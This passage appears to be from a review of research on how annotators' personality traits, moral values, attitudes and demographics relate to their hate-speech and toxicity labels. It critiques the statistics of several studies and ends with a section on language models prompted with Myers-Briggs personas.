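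### Different patterns of answers

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite Sang and Stanton to support their findings on agreeableness and conscientiousness. But that study tested something else, and its results don't show whether any trait makes annotators lenient.

Sang and Stanton asked 170 people to judge two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral. Participants rated statements such as "This post encourages violence" instead of choosing a single label. The researchers started with 39 statements and kept 13, which measured five aspects of a post, including its tendency towards violence, its use of groundless accusations, and its writer's fear or dislike of groups such as foreigners or gay men. Participants also completed the 10-item Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers split them at the median for each trait into high and low groups.

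They then tested for *measurement invariance*, which means that a set of statements works in the same way for different groups. The underlying model is:

answer = usual answer to the statement + (loading × perceived violence) + scatter

"Perceived violence" is how violent the participant thinks the post is. The loading is how strongly an answer depends on that perception, and the scatter is whatever the perception doesn't explain. Researchers make the model stricter in four steps:

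1. The same statements belong together in both groups.
2. The loadings are also equal, so a change in perceived violence has the same effect on the answers of both groups.
3. The usual answers are also equal, so people who perceive the same violence give the same average answer to each statement, whichever group they belong to.
4. The amount of scatter is also equal.

For all five traits, the model fit the data significantly worse at the fourth step, which means that high and low scorers differed in how much their answers scattered.

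This difference is in how much the ratings vary, not in how lenient they are. Suppose conscientious people all answer close to 4 when asked whether a post encourages violence, while less conscientious people give answers from 2 to 5 that also average 4. The second group's answers vary more, but neither group is more severe. Comparing severity would require comparing the groups' average perceptions of the posts, and the researchers report no such comparison. They acknowledge that their results don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

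One result comes closer to showing leniency. For conscientiousness and violence, the third step also made the fit slightly worse (p = 0.047), so the two groups may have answered some statements differently even when they perceived the same violence. But the paper doesn't report which group gave higher answers. The result is also barely significant, and the researchers ran similar tests for several aspects of the posts and all five traits, so a few should fall below 0.05 by chance.

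Careless answering could also explain the scatter. People who don't read the statements properly give more erratic answers and tend to fall into the low group for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Splitting people at the median makes the results harder to interpret, because it treats someone just above the middle like someone at the top. One careless answer to such a short questionnaire could also move a person from one group to the other.

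### Myers-Briggs types

A survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* seems to contradict the finding that agreeable annotators are lenient. It used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types, such as ESFP and INTJ, by four pairs of preferences: extraversion (E) or introversion (I), sensing (S) or intuition (N), thinking (T) or feeling (F), and judging (J) or perceiving (P). "Feeling" types supposedly give more weight to people and personal values when making decisions, which sounds similar to agreeableness.

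The researchers invited students and staff through a university mailing list and received 293 valid responses. Participants read definitions of hate speech and offensive language, judged whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech ("yes" or "no"), and then reported their Myers-Briggs type. In the original dataset, ten of the tweets were labeled "hate speech" and the other ten "offensive" but not hateful.

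ESFPs labelled 67.5% of tweets as hateful, the highest rate of any type. INFJs, ENFPs, ISFJs and INFPs followed, all above 60%, so the five highest rates all came from Feeling types. Only ISTJs, ESTPs and ESFJs fell below 50%. ISTJ and ESTP are Thinking types, but ESFJ is a Feeling type that differs from ESFP by one letter.

The paper describes these differences as significant but reports no significance test. An average of 18 people per type is too few for reliable comparisons. In the first phase of the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, individual annotators' shares of hateful labels had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If annotators varied as much here, we would expect a gap of roughly 16 points between the highest and lowest of the 16 types even if personality made no difference. The actual gap was at least 17.5 points, so most of it could be due to chance.

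The top five types are all Feeling types, which is more interesting than the overall gap. If the order were random, this would happen only about once in 78 times. But a similar pattern could have appeared for any of the eight letters, and the chance of finding at least one is about 10%. Comparing all the Feeling types directly with all the Thinking types would have been more informative.

The survey also used Myers-Briggs, which the paper acknowledges has limited validity as a psychological measure. Sorting people into types discards information, because someone with a slight preference for feeling gets the same letter as someone with an extreme one, but a different letter from someone with a slight preference for thinking. Participants reported their own types instead of taking a test during the survey, so some may have misremembered them or relied on an unreliable online quiz. The survey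 was mainly intended as a comparison for experiments with language models.

If the pattern is real, it doesn't necessarily conflict with the agreeableness result. All 20 tweets in the survey contained offensive language, and half had already been labelled hateful, whereas experts in the misogyny study judged almost two thirds of its tweets not hateful. Labels may depend more on sympathy with the target when a tweet is an obvious attack, and more on charity toward the writer when it is ambiguous.

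Careless answering could also explain why the two studies differ. Someone who clicks randomly in a yes-or-no survey labels about 50% of items hateful. Most types in the Myers-Briggs survey were above that, so careless participants would have looked relatively lenient there, but they would have looked severe in the misogyny study. If careless people also appear less agreeable, agreeable people would look severe in the Myers-Briggs survey and lenient in the misogyny study. This is speculative, particularly since a remembered Myers-Briggs type doesn't depend on how carefully someone answers a questionnaire that day.

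### Rational and irrational beliefs

Yao, Binnewies and colleagues (2025), in *See the words through my eyes*, studied a larger group of 505 annotators in the United States, but measured beliefs instead of broad traits. They started from the psychotherapist Albert Ellis's theory that events upset people indirectly, through their beliefs about those events, and that rigid or extreme beliefs cause more distress.

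The annotators first answered 26 questions about such beliefs. One set concerned "self-downing", the tendency to judge oneself worthless, for example by assuming that being disliked proves one is a bad person. Other sets concerned the need for achievement, the need for approval, the need for comfort, the demand for fairness, and the tendency to condemn other people. These six sets made up an irrationality score. A separate rationality score measured beliefs such as the belief that one still has worth after failing at something important.

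Each annotator then labelled 200 tweets per task as "harmful" or "neutral". The researchers expected beliefs to matter most for ambiguous texts, so they left out obviously abusive tweets and chose 38,009 that an earlier project had labelled "normal" without full agreement. Three people labelled each tweet. The researchers asked them to choose "harmful" if a tweet gave them any negative feeling, such as sadness, anger or unease. A tweet about a dying pet could be labelled "harmful" under this definition, so the labels measure emotional reactions more than offensiveness.

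Annotators labelled 34% of the tweets as harmful on average. Those with higher irrationality and self-downing scores did so more often, and those with higher rationality scores less often, as Ellis's theory predicts. Yao and colleagues describe the directions of these relations and graph them, but don't give the regression coefficients, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. They also don't mention adjusting for repeated labels from the same person.

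Rationality and irrationality scores were positively correlated (0.481). Yao and colleagues consider this compatible with the theory, which doesn't treat the two as simple opposites. The correlation could also come from respondents' habit of agreeing with statements, but that alone can't explain why the two scores predicted the labels in opposite directions.

Careless answering would explain the directions of these relationships. Random answers average 3, which is low for rationality and high for irrationality compared with the three earlier samples that Yao and colleagues cite. Someone labelling at random would also mark 50% of tweets as harmful, well above the average of 34%. The annotators' scores fit this pattern somewhat, with an average of 3.13 for self-downing, compared with 2.02 to 2.47 in the earlier samples, which consisted mostly of students. Yao and colleagues instead believe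 that online labelling work attracts unusually sensitive people. Carelessness alone would move rationality and irrationality scores in opposite directions, so it could explain all the results only if annotators also tended to agree with the questionnaire's statements. A real influence of beliefs, combined with that tendency, would fit the results equally well.

To remove careless work, the researchers included checkpoint questions, recorded how long people took and looked for repetitive answers. They accepted 576 of 695 submissions. But one of their rules could have affected the results. An unusually high or low share of harmful labels counted against a submission, but the researchers could make an exception if the annotator had unusual psychological scores. This would tend to keep severe annotators with extreme beliefs and remove severe annotators with ordinary ones, which would create or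 strengthen the relation the researchers were looking for. The effect may have been small, since an extreme share was not enough by itself to disqualify a submission, but the researchers don't report how often they applied the exception.

### Offensive to me, offensive to someone else

Most labelling tasks don't specify whose offence the annotator should consider. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked annotators about both their own offence and other people's, and agreeableness was related to the two answers in opposite directions.

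The 40 annotators, 31 of them women, rated comments from 0 to 10 on 26 scales, including joy, anger, "vulgar", "offensive to me" and "offensive to someone". The 1,000 comments came from Polish internet forums about news, sport and lifestyle, and a smaller group of annotators had disagreed about two thirds of them. On average, each person rated about 790 comments, far more than in the other studies, and about 32 people rated each comment.

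The researchers measured how each annotator departed from the rest:

annotator's bias = average of (annotator's score − average score for the comment) / standard deviation of scores for the comment

On the "offensive to someone" scale, a positive bias indicates severity and a negative one indicates leniency. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a departure from the other annotators when they mostly agree. If a comment has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 4 is two standard deviations above average. If the standard deviation is 4, the same score is only half a standard deviation above average.

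More agreeable annotators found comments more offensive to themselves but less offensive to someone else. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be sensitive to criticism of themselves but more forgiving of language aimed at others. The lower ratings for "offensive to someone" fit the misogyny study, where agreeable annotators were lenient about attacks on public figures. Conscientious annotators also found comments more offensive to themselves.

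Careless answering can't easily explain the two results together. About 96% of the "offensive to me" scores and 68% of the "offensive to someone" scores were 0, so someone who chose numbers at random would have looked severe on both scales, and agreeable people would have looked lenient on both by comparison.

The evidence is still weak. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, but the researchers discuss correlations as low as 0.1. They tested 130 correlations (five traits against 26 scales), and six or seven of these should be significant by chance alone. The result for "offensive to me" also depends on the few comments that anyone found personally offensive. Agreeable annotators reported stronger emotions of many kinds, both positive and negative, so they may have given higher "offensive to me" ratings because they reacted more strongly in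 general or were readier to use high numbers.

Annotators who reported more stress also tended to find comments more vulgar and somewhat more offensive to others. This fits the interviewee's remark about his mood, although people who are often stressed may also have lasting traits, such as neuroticism, that affect their labels.

The five studies asked annotators for different kinds of judgement, so they do not replicate one another even where their effects are in the same direction.

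| Study | Sample | Measure of personality or beliefs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | 109 US annotators, 30 tweets each | Big Five, 44 items | Agreeable and conscientious annotators gave fewer hateful labels and agreed more with experts |
| Sang and Stanton | 170 people, two posts | Big Five, 10 items | High and low scorers differed in the scatter of their answers; no direction of leniency |
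| *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* | 293 students and staff, 20 tweets | Self-reported Myers-Briggs type | Most Feeling types gave more hateful labels, but ESFJs did not; no significance test |
| Yao and colleagues | 505 US annotators, at least 200 tweets each | 26 questions about rational and irrational beliefs | More "harmful" labels with irrational beliefs, fewer with rational ones |
| Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues | 40 annotators, about 790 Polish comments each | Big Five, 20 items | Agreeable annotators found comments more offensive to themselves and less offensive to others |

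## Traits compared with demographics, attitudes and the text itself

Most studies of personality and moral values test one characteristic at a time, so a correlation between a trait and leniency could be due to another characteristic. An agreeable annotator, for example, may also be older than average, more liberal, or more convinced that hate speech does damage. Other researchers have compared several kinds of characteristic in the same annotators, but they rarely included personality. They found that attitudes to the subject of a text predict labels best and demographics predict them weakly.

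### Attitudes to race and speech

Sap and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were vulgar but harmless, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. The participants then completed seven attitude scales. Two of these measured empathy and altruism, which are closer to traits than to attitudes as the terms are usually used in this field.

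The table gives the correlations with offensiveness ratings. A dash means that the researchers reported no significant correlation.

| Scale | What it measures | Anti-Black posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denial of racial inequality, resentment of minorities | −0.513 | – |
| Harm of hate speech | Belief that hate speech hurts its targets | 0.451 | – |
| Freedom of offensive speech | Belief that even hateful speech should be unrestricted | −0.394 | – |
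| Altruism | Selfless concern for others | 0.380 | – |
| Empathy | Seeing others' perspectives and sharing their feelings | 0.285 | – |
| Traditionalism | Respect for elders, obedience and established norms | −0.206 | 0.252 |
| Language purism | Belief that there is one correct way to use English | −0.154 | 0.106 |
| Conservative politics (for comparison) | Self-reported leaning | −0.374 | 0.171 |

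Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, altruism for 14% and empathy for 8%. Demographics matter much less. Women's ratings were 0.32 standard deviations higher than men's, and Black participants' were 0.30 higher than White participants', which works out at roughly 2.5% of the variation for gender and 1% for race. (The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black.)

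The strongest correlation, with racist beliefs, is also the least surprising. The statements on that scale concern whether racial inequality exists, and one of the posts includes the claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Annotators who agree with the scale's statements may also agree with the post, and people seldom find their own opinions offensive. This agreement is a cause of lenient labels, but it reveals little about an annotator's character. As in D3CODE, annotators completed the questionnaires after labelling, so their ratings may also have influenced their answers.

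More traditionalist and more conservative annotators tend to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive and the vulgar posts as more offensive, so the effects of these traits could cancel out in a dataset that contains both kinds of post.

Sap and colleagues found only slight evidence for their hypothesis that people with racist beliefs would object to posts in African American English. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.089 with ratings of the posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no scale significantly predicted how offensive people found the posts. Black and White participants did not detectably differ in their ratings.

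A second study was closer to ordinary dataset annotation. Its 173 annotators labelled 571 posts, and two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The study cut each attitude scale to a single question and used a model with a separate baseline for each annotator. People with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a coefficient of −0.131). Conservative and traditional annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive (0.143 and 0.137), but some of those posts contained swear words, so they may have been objecting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Empathy and altruism had no significant relation to the ratings. A single question measures a trait poorly, so this does not overturn the first study's result, but the effects of racist beliefs have been easier to reproduce than those of empathy.

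### Whether a trait still matters once attitudes are counted

Sap and colleagues correlated each scale with the ratings separately in the larger study, so their results do not show whether altruism adds anything to racist beliefs. The answer depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose they correlate at −0.5. A regression containing both would then give altruism a coefficient of

(0.380 − 0.513 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.16

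in place of 0.38 when altruism is the only predictor, with every score in standard deviations.

The true effect of altruism may be larger than 0.16, the estimate that controls for racist beliefs. If altruistic people reject racist beliefs because they care about others, then the trait affects the label through the attitude, and controlling for the attitude removes part of the effect we want to measure. In that case 0.38 would be the better estimate. If a liberal upbringing makes people both give altruistic answers and reject racist beliefs, 0.16 would be closer. A survey that measures everything in one sitting can't distinguish these cases. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting labels, where the attitude scale is the better choice.

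### Attitudes to authority, hierarchy and women

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, studied 43 annotators in the United Kingdom. The annotators judged whether 1,600 texts were sexist or misogynistic, with up to 23 people per text, and answered short questionnaires about three attitudes: right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, cultural conservatism and attachment to tradition), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism (the belief that feminism now treats men unfairly).

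Authoritarian annotators were more severe, and those high in social dominance or neosexism were more lenient. The model's log-odds coefficients imply a 70% chance that a woman with moderate scores on all three scales applies the "sexist" label. A high authoritarianism score raises this to 97%, while a high social dominance score lowers it to 30% and a high neosexism score to 33%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarians tend to hold protective, "benevolent" sexist views. This fits the result from the 109 annotators of misogynistic tweets, among whom benevolent sexists were also severe.

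These effects are implausibly large. With so few people, the standard error for high neosexism is 0.60, and a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. An effect that large would move the probability from 70% to about 30%. Significant estimates in a study this small are usually too large, because smaller ones would not have reached significance. The results for authoritarianism are also uneven, because annotators with *very* high scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores.

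Agreement among the annotators was only 0.02, where 0 is chance. It could be this low because some annotators rated much more harshly than others, even if they all ranked the texts alike, or because annotators paid little attention to the texts.

Jiang and colleagues extended a pilot by Gavin Abercrombie and others in their group that had found no link between attitudes and labels. Even the follow-up could reliably detect only very large effects, so the pilot's null result is weak evidence that attitudes are irrelevant. The two findings are compatible with a moderate effect that the pilot missed and the follow-up exaggerated.

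### Annotators and texts in one model

The largest comparison so far is *Who and What?*, in which Maximilian Maurer, Maximilian Linde and Gabriella Lapesa reanalysed four disaggregated datasets. They combined everything known about the annotators with more than 300 features of the texts, such as word length, the number of negative words and the number of slurs. They also included *interactions*, which allow a characteristic to matter more for some texts or people than for others. For example, an interaction between gender and slurs would capture any tendency for women to react more strongly than men to texts with slurs.

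The model for the smallest dataset had 455 possible effects, and a conventional test at the 0.05 level would declare about 23 of them significant even if none were real. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian regression, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior. Their "horseshoe" prior was that most effects are close to zero. It pulls small or uncertain estimates almost to zero but leaves large, clear ones nearly unchanged. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval, the range with a 90% probability, under the model, of containing the true value, excluded zero. The model also gave each annotator and each text its own baseline.

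| Dataset | Annotators analysed | Annotator characteristics that survived alone |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | None |
| D3CODE, two random halves | 4,309 in total | Care, in both halves |
| Toxicity dataset by Deepak Kumar and colleagues | 10,958 before sampling | Two attitudes to the specific comment, in all three subsets |

In POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, five of the seven surviving effects came from features of the text. Comments with more negative or hateful words were rated more offensive, as were those that mentioned nationalities, religious groups or political groups. In Measuring Hate Speech, 11 of the 15 surviving effects came from the text.

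If a slur raises everybody's rating by one point, it explains why one comment gets higher labels than another, but not why some annotators rate the same comment more leniently than others. Text features like these help explain leniency only when they affect annotators differently. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words made more difference to older annotators' ratings than to younger ones'. Annot characteristics can also interact with each other. In Measuring Hate Speech, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, which a study that looked at age alone could easily miss.

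One interaction, in which Hindu annotators seemed lenient about comments full of slang, misspellings and foreign scripts, was a coincidence. When the researchers inspected the data, they found that more Hindu annotators than usual had happened to receive such comments and had tended to rate them as not hateful. With hundreds of possible combinations, some interactions will be coincidences like this one, and a statistical filter can't remove them all.

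The finding that no characteristics survived mainly concerns demographics, politics and, in Measuring Hate Speech, some general attitudes. It is not direct evidence about traits, because neither dataset includes a personality or moral questionnaire.

### The result for care

D3CODE includes moral values, and Maurer and his colleagues split its annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. Care was the only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves. The model included all six moral foundations along with country, age, gender and socio-economic status, so this is better evidence than the original D3CODE analyses, which tested the foundations one at a time. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the result appeared in two separate groups of about 2,150 people each. A habit of choosing strong answers could still explain it, since both halves would contain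 people with that habit.

Purity did not show an effect by itself in both halves. This makes it more likely that its small effect in the earlier analysis came from its overlap with care, although the prior might have removed an effect that small even if it were real.

A feature can affect ratings even if it does not survive as a predictor. No text feature survived alone in either half of D3CODE, though insulting words surely affect how offensive a comment seems. The baseline for each text can absorb much of the words' effect, and the interactions can absorb more. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between annotators' characteristics and particular kinds of word. Women, for instance, may give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. About half of the surviving effects appeared in only one of the two halves, so many of these patterns may not hold for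 new annotators.

### Attitudes that nearly restate the label

The fourth dataset contains social media comments rated for toxicity. For each comment, annotators also said whether they were fine with seeing it and whether it should be removed. These two answers were the only characteristics retained on their own in all three subsets the researchers analysed. People gave lower toxicity ratings to comments they didn't mind seeing and higher ratings to comments they wanted removed.

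This result would be hard to avoid, because an annotator who has just called a comment "extremely toxic" will rarely add that they are happy to see it and that it should stay online. All three answers express the same reaction to the comment, so two of them predict the third very well, but they don't show what caused that reaction.

Including them may also have hidden other causes. Suppose devout annotators are more severe, so they both rate a comment as toxic and want it removed. Once the model includes the answer about removal, religion adds little to the prediction and drops out of the results, even though it influenced both answers. The fact that demographics and general attitudes dropped out in this dataset is therefore weaker evidence against their influence than it first appears. Altruism and racist beliefs raise the same problem in a milder form. The closer a predictor is to the label,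 the better it predicts the label and the more it hides other causes.

### How repeated labels create false differences

The null result for POPQUORN contradicts the paper that introduced the dataset. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 annotators to match the US population in sex, age and race, and had each rate about 50 comments from 1 to 5. They reported that Black annotators gave higher ratings than every other racial group, that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, and that non-binary annotators gave lower ratings than men and women, who did not differ significantly from each other.

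Their model gave each comment a baseline but not each annotator. It therefore treated the 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. A small invented example shows what this does. Two groups of five annotators each rate 50 comments, and their personal averages are:

| Group | Annotators' average ratings | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1 | 2.3 |

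The gap between the groups is 0.3, but people within each group differ by up to 1.6. If we had recruited a slightly different five for either group, the gap could easily have vanished or reversed. A test that compares the ten people gives the gap a standard error of 0.4, and chance alone would produce one this large nearly half the time. If we instead compare 250 ratings with 250 ratings, we count each person 50 times. Assuming single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error falls to about 0.1, and the same gap appears to have only about a 0.2% probability of arising by chance, although we have learned nothing new about the groups.

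When Maurer and his colleagues repeated the original POPQUORN analysis with a baseline for each annotator, none of the demographic effects remained significant. The coefficient for Black annotators hardly changed, from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error grew from 0.045 to 0.160 and its p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. For people aged 60 to 64, the p-value rose from 0.0001 to 0.29.

The size of the change also reveals how much annotators differ. For a characteristic that stays the same across a person's labels, ignoring the repetition makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

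√(1 + (labels per person − 1) × share of variation due to the person)

The factor here was about 3.6 with 50 labels per person, which implies that roughly a quarter of the variation not explained by the comments came from differences between annotators. The original analysis would have been fine if that share had been zero.

The corrected result leaves open whether race and age have an effect. The coefficient for Black annotators could plausibly lie between about −0.13 and 0.50, a range that includes both no difference and half a point on a five-point scale. A sample of 262 people is too small to settle the question, however many comments each person rates. The same applies to personality, because a trait score also describes the annotator rather than the individual label.

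### Groups and individuals

Even a real difference between groups may say little about any one member. Statisticians call it the *ecological fallacy* to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of the individuals in it. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, a sample of the Kumar dataset, and trained three kinds of classifier:

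- The baseline had a separate component for each annotator, which learned from that person's earlier labels.
- The group version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.
- The random version had the same structure, but the researchers shuffled people between the groups.

The shuffled version matters because a larger classifier may do better simply because of its size. Neither addition helped. On a scale from 0 to 100, predictions for men scored 68.0 with the baseline, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences between the three versions was significant for any group.

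Demographics could not easily improve predictions in this test, because the baseline already had about 20 of each annotator's labels to learn from. If women were slightly more severe than men, the classifier could learn each woman's severity from her labels, and her gender would add nothing. It would be more useful to know whether demographics help predict the labels of annotators with no labels in the training data.

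In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual annotators' labels from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID unique to the annotator.

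For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new annotators, demographics brought almost no improvement over the text. The small gain for known annotators came mainly from people with an unusual combination of characteristics. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description works as an identification number, and the model can learn how she labels without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

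Annotators therefore have individual patterns that a model can learn and that four standard demographic facts don't capture. Personality and moral values are obvious candidates for explaining the rest, and Orlikowski and colleagues mention both. But an identification number stands for everything stable about how a person labels, including carelessness and a preference for the middle of the scale, so the success of using these numbers is not evidence for traits in particular. None of these studies gave a model annotators' trait scores and tested it on new annotators.

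Trait scores might not predict ratings well either. Even with the correlation of −0.513 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, knowing a person's beliefs would reduce the typical error in guessing their average rating by only about 14%. The reduction would be smaller for most of the traits and values studied.

### Disagreement that no grouping explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked whether there is some disagreement that no characteristic, known or unknown, can explain. They looked at *polarization*, in which annotators' labels form separate peaks instead of spreading around one. Their measure is 0 when the labels form a single peak and 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height. If three people rate a comment 1 and two rate it 5, the second peak is two thirds as high as the first, so the measure is 0.67.

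If all men chose 1 and all women chose 5, neither group would be polarized, so gender would account for the split. The researchers extended this idea to every possible group of at least three annotators. If even the least polarized group scored above 0, they called the remaining polarization "inherent". They found it in many comments from the Kumar and Sap datasets, but in none from the two DICES datasets of chatbot conversations.

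They suggest that the first two datasets may lack annotators from some hidden group, which would explain the contrast, but the number of labels is enough to explain it. Kumar's and Sap's comments mostly had five or six labels each. If five people choose 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no three of them have chosen the same label or a run of neighbouring ones, so every possible group has at least two peaks and the measure can't reach 0. With eleven labels on a five-point scale, at least three people must have chosen the same option, and those three form a group with no polarization. The DICES conversations had about 70 labels or more, so they could not have shown inherent polarization whatever the annotators were like.

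The finding is therefore a reason to collect more labels per text, but it isn't evidence that some disagreement has no cause. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a meaningful characteristic explains the disagreement, because any three people who happen to agree count as a group.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also compared recorded groups with random groups of the same size, using their new measure, which runs from −1 to 1. Race made a significant difference in three of the four datasets and gender in two. Most of the significant values in the DICES data were between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sign is hard to interpret because Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos treat a positive value as disagreement with other groups, but their formula gives a positive value when a group is more divided within itself than a random one.

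### How much of the variation remains

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, give the broadest estimate of what group characteristics explain. They searched 1,062 papers for safety datasets that recorded both annotators' demographics and some information about where they came from, and found only eight. These cover offensive comments, chatbot conversations and AI-generated pictures.

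For each dataset, they first fitted a model with a baseline for each annotator and each item, and measured how much the annotators' baselines varied. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and measured how far that variation shrank. If the variation fell from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, demographics would account for 10% of the differences between annotators. They did the same with *cultural zones*, groups of countries with similar values according to the World Values Survey.

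| Dataset | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zones |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Demographics improved the model significantly in six of the eight datasets, and so did cultural zones.

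The average for cultural zones depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset and falls to about 3% without it. In that dataset, annotators from each culture rated a different set of pictures, so the differences between cultures could be partly due to the pictures.

Cultural zones explained nearly as much variation between annotators after Saakyan and colleagues accounted for demographics as before, so the two overlap little. Combining the reductions for each dataset leaves an average of about 90% of the variation unexplained, ranging from 78% in CulturalFrames to 96% in PRISM. In D3CODE, 94% is unexplained, and roughly 90% would remain after subtracting the 3% or so that care scores seem to explain.

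The remaining 90% is an upper limit on what other traits and values could explain, and the true figure is probably well below it. It also includes the effect of attitudes to the subject of the text, which accounted for up to a quarter of the variation in Sap's study of anti-Black posts. Annotators' knowledge matters too. *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Saakyan and colleagues did not include personality scores in their models, so it is unknown how much of the 90% the Big Five explain.

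## Language models told to label as a given personality

A *persona prompt* tells a language model to answer as a certain kind of person. Researchers can't change a human annotator's personality and ask them to label the same tweet again, but they can do something that looks similar with a model by changing its persona. The model, the text and the question stay the same, so a consistent change in the label must come from the prompt.

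Language models increasingly label text in place of people, as Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. Prompting one model with different personas seems to offer a varied group of annotators for little more than the cost of running that model. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), for example, proposes having both a Muslim persona and a Catholic persona label hate speech aimed at Muslims. This only helps if the personas label texts as the corresponding people would.

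### Sixteen personas and four small models

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* surveyed 293 people, then put the same question to four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each has 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The prompt named one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types and added a short description, such as "enthusiastic, imaginative, and warm" for ENFP. The model then had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a post was hate speech. The researchers turned off random variation, so a model with a given persona always gave the same post the same label.

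The posts came from three datasets: 365 from CREHate, 1,142 from HateXplain and 20,620 from a collection of tweets by Thomas Davidson and colleagues. Annotators from all five countries in CREHate had judged the 365 CREHate posts hateful, so the only error a model could make on them was to answer "no". Ministral often answered "no" to 70% or more of them, and Mamba typically to 30% to 50%. The choice of model made a large difference whatever the persona.

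Qwen labeled 63% of the Davidson tweets differently when its persona changed from ENFP to ESFP, although these types differ by only one letter. The INTJ and ISTJ personas, whose labels were the most similar of any pair the researchers mention, differed on 8%.

The researchers looked at the model's scores to understand the 63%. A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" gives a gap, which equals the log-odds of "yes" if these are the only two possible answers. For example, scores of 21 for "yes" and 19 for "no" give a gap of 2 and an 88% probability of "yes". With random variation off, the model always produces the more likely word, so even a tiny positive gap leads to a "yes".

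With the ESFP persona, Qwen's gap was above zero for every tweet, so it labelled them all hateful. With the ENFP persona, the gaps were spread around zero and slightly more often negative. Since ESFP always produced a "yes", the 63% disagreement between the personas means that ENFP produced a "no" for 63% of the tweets. The disagreement is entirely due to ENFP being more lenient. A human annotator who marked everything as hateful would probably fail a quality check.

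### The reversal of Thinking and Feeling

"Thinking" personas produced higher "yes" scores than "Feeling" personas in all four models, and "Judging" personas produced higher ones than "Perceiving" personas in three. Among the people in the survey, however, the five types that labelled the most tweets as hateful were all Feeling types. Anyone who used these personas to imitate a mixed group of annotators could get the difference between Thinking and Feeling types backwards. (The survey showed no clear pattern for Judging types.)

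For this comparison, the researchers used the "yes" score alone instead of the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the "yes" score rises from 21 to 23 while the "no" score rises from 19 to 24, the probability of a "yes" falls from 88% to 27%. The CREHate labels are better evidence. Qwen and Llama missed fewer of the hateful posts in CREHate with Thinking and Judging personas such as ENTJ and ISTJ, so the reversal seems to affect the labels of at least two models.

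This pattern has exceptions. ESFP, a Feeling type, was the most severe type in the human survey, and the ESFP persona made Qwen mark everything. ENFPs were also among the most severe people surveyed, but the ENFP persona was lenient.

The researchers conclude that personas exaggerate differences between people, perhaps because the models rely on stereotypes suggested by the descriptions. Qwen's labels support the claim of exaggeration. Its share of hateful labels differed by 63 percentage points between ENFP and ESFP, whereas the average shares for most human types were within about 20 points of one another. Part of this contrast arises because each human average combines about 18 people, which hides individual extremes, while each persona's share comes from a single set of answers.

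### Larger and newer models

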